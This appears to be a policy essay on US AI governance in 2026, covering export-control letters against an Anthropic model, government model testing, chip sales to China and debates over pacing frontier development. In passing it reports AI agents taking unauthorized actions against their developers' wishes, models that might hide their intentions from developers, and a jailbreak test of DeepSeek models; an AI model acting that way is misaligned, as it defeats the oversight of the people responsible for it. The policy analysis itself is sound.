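Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, but Fable was a commercial product with a huge number of American users. Officials used export controls anyway because Congress had never given the government a general power to block an AI model, and ten days earlier Trump's order had ruled out using its own authority to create a licensing system.

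The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments review licence applications but do not necessarily review these letters. According to S&P Global (2026), they had not reviewed the letters in this case.

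This was conversion, the use of an existing institution for a new purpose, and it also resulted from hardening. The campaign to restrict China's chips had produced an experienced office and an established legal procedure, so when a model alarmed officials, they could act within a day. An agency that tested products for safety would probably have asked for different evidence and acted more slowly, but no such agency had power over AI.

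The letter's legal basis was weak in several places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter after Bloomberg published it. The letter restricted people of every foreign nationality, but it cited a regulation on military intelligence that applies to certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter also did not specify what military intelligence use it was meant to prevent.

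A bigger difficulty was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under a rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, and the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

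The government could respond that foreign companies can learn a lot from a model's answers alone. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model huge numbers of questions and uses the replies to train its own. Anthropic itself had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review questioned this argument because the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology, but the letter did not make it.

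Trump's officials had made their own position harder in May 2025 by rescinding Biden's Diffusion rule, which would have put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list. Even that rule would not have done what they wanted in June 2026, because a control on weights would have affected some of Anthropic's engineers and hardly any of its customers. Rozenshtein pointed out that those engineers might include people needed to fix the problem.

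Transformer argued that the ban on foreigners was a pretext, and that officials wanted Fable off the market for everyone and knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. It quoted an Axios report in which an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This is good evidence about the purpose, because time to repair government networks is useful against any hacker, Chinese or American.

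The episode also changed what Washington was trying to control. Compute had attracted strategists in 2020 partly because chips are physical objects that few factories can make. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that a system designed to control physical goods may not work well on capabilities that people reach over the internet. In one respect the system worked better on a model than on chips, since a single letter shut down a model worldwide in an evening, while smugglers have moved restricted chips for years. But this works only for models that run on a company's own servers. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and the best open Chinese models are only months behind, so a ban on an American model can give defenders only a little more time.

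The restrictions also hurt American interests abroad. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to impose them as a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Under the market-share view, America wins when the rest of the world depends on its technology, but foreign governments now had a recent example of the risks of that dependence.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

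OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. In late June two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the request said officials made it because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

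OpenAI agreed but said that this should not become the "long-term default". Its engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description and said that "no such permission is required or granted".

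Officials also restricted OpenAI, a company they got on with, and gave the same reason, which weakens the theory that the government acted against Anthropic purely out of spite. They did treat OpenAI more gently, sending it a request in advance, while Anthropic received an order three days after its launch.

The White House official was formally right, since the June order forbade compulsory approval. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A company that had watched a competitor lose its main product overnight was not entirely free to decline. Members of both parties were uneasy about this. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas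 Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies three days later. They had no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A test of hacking ability has good reason to be secret, because its details could help attackers, but hiding the procedure as well is harder to justify. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing what the framework contained.

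Anthropic wanted a law. Days before the June letter, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The government then used that power on Anthropic without the protection he had proposed. Transformer similarly complained that Washington had created a licensing system with no agreed tests or thresholds.

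### The "super intelligence" order and the Clayton task force

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A week earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The new term covers exactly what American law already defined as AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

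The September order's change of vocabulary is probably not important, because it replaced one label with another and left the definition alone. Hall found that paradigms are built into the words officials use, but the British officials he studied started talking differently about money and inflation because they had come to think differently about them. The new label may also cause confusion, since researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and a federal report might now use "super intelligence" for a program that sorts forms.

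The same day, leading technology executives came to the White House for the signing of a safety accord. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the accord as a non-binding document with four tiers. Developers of the most advanced models promised several layers of internal controls, regular stress tests and audits by independent evaluators. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

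A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's AI policy. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, in Trump's first term. His co-chair, Scott Kupor, came from Silicon Valley and heads the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the members. The group has 120 days, so its work should end around the start of February 2027.

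The administration was divided over how much oversight it wanted. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had pushed behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. By October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, were wary of anything that might slow development. They also suspected that leading companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors.

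Kupor told Curi that fixed rules would quickly go out of date. He and other officials expected to rely heavily on outside audits and reports to company boards, because a company that misleads its investors about risks can face serious trouble under securities law. That gives listed companies an incentive to be honest about audit results. But securities law protects shareholders, and people harmed by a cyberattack may not own shares in the company.

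Kupor thought the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. He allowed for disagreement about methods, but on the goal he said "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else" and "we need to win."

### Chips for China and talks with Beijing

While the government was tightening control of American models, it was relaxing its limits on chips for China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote Trump's H200 decision into its rules. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse export applications, but they would now consider each one on its merits if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and its memory speed was under a set limit. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips do not.

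The rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, and a seller may not send China more than half as much of a product as it supplies to American customers. Exporters still need a licence for any data-centre chip above the old limit of 4,800. The department had changed the setting of an existing tool, but the change made the market-share view part of export officials' daily routine, which it had not been in 2025.

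By July, Kessler's bureau had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the month of Trump's truce with Xi. This was the longest gap since 2008, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The timing suggests that officials were protecting the truce, though Kessler did not say so. Meanwhile, the bureau was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million.

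The older compute-race paradigm kept strong support in Congress after it lost influence in the White House, and many members wanted a harder line. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use restricted American technology over the internet. That could stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. The same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, later pressed Kessler on why the bureau had ignored a letter from four committee chairmen about high-risk imports such as chipmaking equipment.

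Trump also continued to deal directly with Xi. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for handling incidents. Such a channel makes sense only if both sides accept that an accident or misunderstanding involving AI could hurt them both. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures that autumn about misbehaving AI agents made that easier to believe.

Talks are nevertheless weak evidence of a new paradigm, because rivals have good reason to avoid accidents even when they intend to keep competing. Biden's team opened its own talks with Beijing on AI risks while it was tightening the chip controls. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. It would be stronger evidence if either government accepted a limit on its own frontier models in exchange for a limit on the other's.

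### Public anxiety and campaign money

Public anxiety about AI was growing by the autumn, as Leong and Curi noted. Kupor said the administration had an obligation to show Americans that it took their concerns seriously.

Such anxiety gives politicians a reason to support oversight. It does not show whether people would accept slower development if it risked falling behind China, which is how supporters of the race usually present the choice, or how many would change their vote over the issue. Monetarism benefited in 1979 from widespread anger about inflation and strikes, which voters experienced every week, whereas most of the AI dangers that worry people are still in the future.

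The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the campaign for the November midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes strict rules on AI and wants one national standard instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

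The second group also supports export controls on AI chips. Voters could therefore choose a candidate who promised stricter rules for American companies and still get someone committed to the race with China. Strong public support for regulation might not weaken the compute-race paradigm.

### How far the paradigm had moved

The best evidence of change is the shift in authority. In 2025 Trump, Lutnick and Sacks made most of the decisions on AI. By the end of 2026 the director of the NSA could decide which models needed attention, the Commerce Department's testers examined them, and the director of national intelligence was in charge of overall policy. Bessent and Wiles had come to advocate oversight, and Sacks had left the government. Hall expected authority to shift before ideas changed. But authority had moved largely to security officials, who are unlikely to stop thinking of AI as a contest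 because their job is to protect the country from rivals.

The government briefly put security ahead of speed. It kept one of the country's best models from its own citizens for 18 days and delayed another. On the day the restriction ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, whereas the 2025 Action Plan had been enthusiastic about AI. But Trump had rejected one draft of the testing order because it might reduce America's lead, and he let both companies sell their models once they had added safeguards or passed tests. Officials treated security as a condition for continuing the race. Anthropic went further in November and voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

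New routines were forming but were still fragile. Three leading developers had let the government review their top models, and that number could grow. The reviews depended on an unpublished framework, a non-binding accord and developers' fear of another letter. A new president could end the reviews in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order.

There was also no organised alternative to the race. Amodei's proposal for a power to block unsafe models came closest, but he is among the strongest supporters of chip controls. Neither faction around Trump argued that the United States should stop trying to win.

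By Hall's definitions this was a second-order change, in which the government added new tools but kept its main goal. It also looks much like the stretching of the 1970s. In the spring of 2026 the race view barely addressed the danger that America's own models might pose to America, so officials used whatever law they had. The resulting policy was not very coherent, because the government treated access to an American model as a possible threat to national security while it licensed the sale of chips that could help China build a similar one. Supporters can defend each decision separately, just as British ministers could defend each of their incomes policies. They can point out that a hacker could use Fable at once, while building a new model with new chips takes months.

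## 2018 to 2026: what happened to safety concerns inside the race

In 2018 many people who worried about AI safety saw a race as one of the main dangers. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that competitors would cut corners on safety. That April OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if it came close to building AGI first, because OpenAI feared that a race late in AGI development would leave no time for precautions. By May 2026 Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with safety as its stated purpose, was urging Washington to widen America's lead over China in AI.

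Some people had come to support the race for the sake of safety, reasoning that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down. Others wanted to use control over chips both to hold back China and to make AI safer. Governments and companies also narrowed or dropped safety work, sometimes citing competition. This may be crowding out, in which one concern loses attention, staff, money or legitimacy because another frames the whole debate. Crowding out is hard to prove because it requires evidence that the work would have continued without the race.

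### Racing to gain time for caution

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. His stated aim was for democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and he did not propose using their lead to slow down.

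Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made that argument in June 2024, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. It has five steps:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. Its developers may not be able to control it, so they may have to stop for six months at a critical moment or spend much of their computing power on safety research.
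3. With a rival two months behind, they would not dare. With a rival two years behind, they could.
4. A treaty would not hold, because either side could win by secretly breaking it.
5. Democracies should therefore build a large lead and "cash in" parts of it for safety.

The third step is plausible, and others have adopted it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and discourage governments from regulating. Anthropic thought stricter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argued that Chinese developers were less careful, since only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these companies, and a developer can test a model without publishing the results, but the figure still gives some reason to care who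 is ahead.

The second step depends on how long safety research will take. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. If so, America could not realistically get a long enough lead and would need an agreement with China.

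### Whether a leader would spend its lead

Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that whoever is ahead will use the time for caution. But several companies share a national lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that slows down will therefore lose ground to an American competitor long before a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the final stages, which might solve this, but so far the government has left development to the companies.

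The government's own record on safety is mostly discouraging. Sullivan's 2022 standard, "as large of a lead as possible", meant that no part of the lead could be given up for safety or anything else. Trump postponed his order on model testing to protect America's lead, and when he gave up part of the lead in chips, he did it for revenue. The controls of June 2026 are an exception, though they held back finished models and did not restrict training.

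Aschenbrenner's historical precedent was nuclear weapons, where the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. But the United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not turn it into a system of control. Its 1946 plan for international control failed at the United Nations. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The wartime bomb project is also a discouraging precedent. Fear of a German bomb had started it, but the work continued after the Allies learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left for that reason.

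Parts of the argument are also in some tension with each other. Aschenbrenner thought that even a few months' lead might be decisive, and that a country falling behind would be tempted to attack the leader's data centres. If so, pausing for six months would be an enormous risk for the leader, but pressing on would give its rival a reason to attack. He suggested offering China a deal once it clearly could not win, promising it a share of the benefits and no interference in its affairs. China's leaders would then have to trust a country that could break its promise with few consequences.

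In the argument's favour, nobody has had a two-year lead in frontier AI, so no one knows how a government that felt that secure would behave. Slowing down may also reduce a lead by less than expected. Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close partly by distilling American models. If so, slower progress in America would also slow them down. *America First* made a similar point about open models from the rest of the world, which it described as speculation.

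### Compute governance as a safety tool

Some safety researchers wanted to use chips to oversee every large developer, including American ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) described in detail how this could work. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who helped write it, had also co-written the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

Like the strategists in Washington, they thought compute was easier to control than data or algorithms. They added that large training runs are hard to hide, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and that officials can count chips and operations. Governments could therefore see who is training powerful models, for example by keeping an international register of AI chips. They could also steer computing power towards beneficial research, or change the pace of progress. To enforce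 rules, they could limit how many chips can be linked together, or require several parties to approve a risky training run.

The group disagreed about which of these ideas were desirable. They warned that such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power, that better algorithms would let developers do more with fewer chips, and that some small models might be dangerous too.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report to the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order did not require anyone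 to get permission to train or release a model.

An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 percent of that speed. Reaching the threshold would then take:

10²⁶ / (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

A company with 25,000 H100s would need about four months for the training run. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, the run would cost about $140 million. By most outside estimates, no model released before the order had used that much compute, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

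DeepSeek's V3 later illustrated the problem that better algorithms pose for a compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of the threshold, so an American company could have trained the same model without telling the government.

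### What ended with the executive order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the government lost its only general power to make frontier developers report on their training and safety tests. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Government testers could still examine models under voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024.

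Officials kept using compute to control exports. The export controls and the reporting requirement both relied on counting operations, but only the export controls had hardened. They also had a permanent law behind them, while the reporting requirement depended on an order that a new president could cancel.

It is not obvious that the race led Trump to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, since hostility to regulation and to Biden would probably have been enough. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. A week after the repeal, David Sacks brought China into the argument by using DeepSeek's success to defend the decision.

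Many safety advocates continued to support export controls. In June 2026 Amodei listed export controls, transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs among the policies that safety advocates had concentrated on because little else seemed possible. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called blocking sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China perhaps the most important action available. His main reason was to prevent an AI-powered dictatorship, which is a different danger from losing control of AI.

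Using chips for both purposes has a drawback that supporters tend to understate. A safety agreement with China would be easier to enforce if both countries depended on the same few suppliers. Export controls could slow China down in the short run, but they also give it a reason to build its own supply chain, and Sastry and colleagues listed such decoupling among the risks. If China succeeds, a register kept by American and allied chipmakers will miss the chips that are most important to count under a treaty.

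### Safety renamed, narrowed or dropped

The change of tone was most public at the international AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit. There, JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned other governments against technology deals with authoritarian states. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

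Competition with China was one of several influences on the 2025 Paris AI summit. France wanted investment, and President Macron announced €109 billion for AI there. Britain said it had refused to sign the summit's declaration partly because it did not deal adequately with national security, an objection that the text paid too little attention to some risks.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team to study criminal uses of AI jointly with the Home Office. The institute continued to study whether people could lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The change narrowed the institute's work but left its research on catastrophic risks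 in place, and may have protected it.

The American institute changed more. In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that new instructions for its research partners removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new tasks included testing American and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, looking for hidden functions in foreign AI, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

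The centre's later test of DeepSeek's models is an example of safety work that continued as part of the race. Anthropic cites its finding that one version of R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. The finding is useful for safety, but an American company can also use it to argue against buying Chinese models. Because the centre's job is partly to promote American AI, it has less reason to publish an equally unflattering comparison of American models. But its staff could still run such tests, and in 2026 the government relied on the centre to examine GPT-5.6.

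As with the executive order, the clearest losses have explanations other than the race. Work on bias and fairness had become a partisan issue in the United States, and Lutnick's complaint was about censorship. The goal of beating China may have made it easier to drop such work, but neither government needed to cite the race to drop it.

### The China argument against SB 1047

Opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, explicitly cited the AI race as a reason to reject it. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued companies whose models caused catastrophic harm.

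In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who had introduced the AI safety bill SB 1047. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because the technology affected America's competitiveness and national security. Some investors said more bluntly that the bill would help China. But Anthropic, which also favoured competing with China, concluded after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

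The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. His published reasons were that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used them. He did not cite China. The state's technology industry had lobbied hard against the bill, and its importance to California's economy would have given him a reason to listen even without the China argument. That argument was part of the campaign, but there is no good evidence that it decided the outcome.

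A weaker law, SB 53, passed the following year. It made large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but dropped the compulsory audits. Anthropic supported it and a similar law in New York, according to Amodei. Competition with China was a useful argument for opponents of regulation, but it did not always win. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, even though the proposal's supporters had warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

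### "AGI realism" and its critics

Aschenbrenner called his position "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must not botch the job. Some critics deny that anyone can win such a race. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark argued that the strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China, because the first country to build superintelligence loses along with everyone else if nobody knows how to control it. This objection is decisive if the control problem remains unsolved, but Aschenbrenner wanted a lead because it would give researchers time to solve it.

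Others think talking this way makes the danger worse. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account of a deadly national contest helps create one. It draws on research by Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments repeatedly failed to deal with threats to humanity because they treated them as threats to the nation. A government that sees AI as a weapon its rival must not get first will respond with secrecy and military force, and joint safety measures will look like weakness. *Current Affairs* similarly accused Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic" division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

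This warning is serious, but the nuclear record is mixed. National rivalry produced tens of thousands of warheads, but officials who thought in terms of national security also negotiated the treaties that later removed many of them.

Some people with a security background think security officials are the best allies of AI safety. In his May 2025 speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, argued that America was in one race with China for economic and military power and another against time to keep control of the AI it was building, and he warned against confusing the two. He wanted Manhattan Project-scale funding for alignment research, classified tests for loss of control, and shutdown mechanisms that AI could not override. He also wanted tighter chip controls and faster military use of AI. But he thought the race to AGI could not be won, "only survived",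 and that America probably needed a "grand bargain" with China.

His speech shows that someone can take China seriously as a rival and still want a treaty. It is weaker evidence of how security officials act in office, because he had left the government and was addressing people who worked on AI safety. Events in 2026 partly supported him. Within months of becoming alarmed about Mythos, security agencies had obtained the early access to frontier models that safety advocates had spent years asking for. But the official test covered only hacking. Security agencies could easily recognise the threat from a model that finds flaws in government networks, but many safety researchers worry most about a model that hides its intentions from its own developer, which fits less well with the agencies' usual work.

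### The Anthropic delay

In 2026 a series of incidents in which AI agents acted against their developers' wishes made loss of control harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

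On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" given how close together American competitors are.

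Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each generation of AI now helps build the next. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers.

Forecasters estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model, so the two sets of results are not independent.

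| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

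The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect, but even a gain several times larger would be only a couple of weeks. A waiting period gains more because it applies to every new model, but the gain is limited because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. None of the measures gains close to the year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk.

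Critics found the offer inadequate. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since a company that has just finished pretraining a model might spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has delayed its work or kept to its normal schedule.

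Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, explained why a worried company might still refuse to stop. Suppose it thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds powerful AI first, and 60 percent if a competitor does. It would then expect stopping alone to make the world less safe. The reasoning is valid, but every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, none will stop.

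Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause for a related reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He addressed the fear that China would catch up while America slowed down partly by supporting three bills that would tighten chip controls, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei asked America to use some of its lead for safety and protect the rest by holding China back, much as Aschenbrenner had recommended. Lifland wanted to stop AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed.

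A company acting alone may have more influence by trying out rules than by buying time. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which competitors copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence by staying in front. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Later that month the White House accord with AI companies recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic may not have caused this, since the incidents had put pressure on everyone, but it had shown that a leading company would accept the arrangement.

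## What could displace the compute-race paradigm

At the end of 2026 the compute-race paradigm had been stretched considerably, but nobody with power in Washington had given up the goal of winning the race. In Britain in the 1970s, visible economic failures helped discredit the old framework and made room for alternatives. The same could happen to this paradigm, but people would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

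### A race without an agreed score

British officials in the 1970s got new figures for prices and unemployment every month. In August 1975 retail prices were almost 27 percent higher than a year earlier. As Blyth argued, someone still had to convince the public of who was to blame, but both sides were arguing about the same inflation figure, which voters could check against their shopping bills.

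Whether America is far ahead, slightly ahead or behind in the AI race depends on what winning means. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put America's best laboratories six to nine months ahead of China's and said the United States had about seven times as much computing power. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar and colleagues, 2026) warned that American businesses were adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones. The race is for decisive AI, which does not exist yet, and nobody has set a date by which it should.

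Even a single measure can be hard to interpret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, were doubling about every 3.6 months, but also that capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, although some estimates come from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. Such an error would affect American and Chinese models alike, so it matters more for judging how close AGI is than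 for judging who is ahead.

Much of the best evidence is also secret. Anthropic gave evaluators internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it might help competitors. ChinaTalk complained in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Washington cannot know how China uses American computing power unless sellers must identify their customers, and could only hope that officials had a credible secret estimate. Critics of the race view have nothing comparable to the economic model that a 1975 law made the Treasury open to outsiders, who used it to challenge the Treasury's judgment.

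Supporters can also treat nearly any result as a reason to continue. If Chinese models are close behind, America has to hurry, and if they are far behind, the policy is working. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that America's real advantage was its much larger stock of chips. Although the paper made this argument before the results were in, anyone who accepted it would no longer count a Chinese model that matched America's best as evidence against the policy.

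It helps, then, to ask in advance what supporters expect and which results they would struggle to explain. Five developments could become serious anomalies.

### If compute stops predicting capability

Supporters of the compute-race paradigm expect the country with the most computing power to build the best AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argued that the export controls were always mainly about advanced AI rather than semiconductors. Advanced AI took roughly 25,000 chips to train in 2023 and might take millions by 2030. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) said that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* was more careful, arguing that the effect on world politics depends on whether the scaling laws continue to hold.

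There was little sign in late 2026 that AI progress was slowing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep AI-assisted research from speeding up progress further. Mowshowitz reckoned that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

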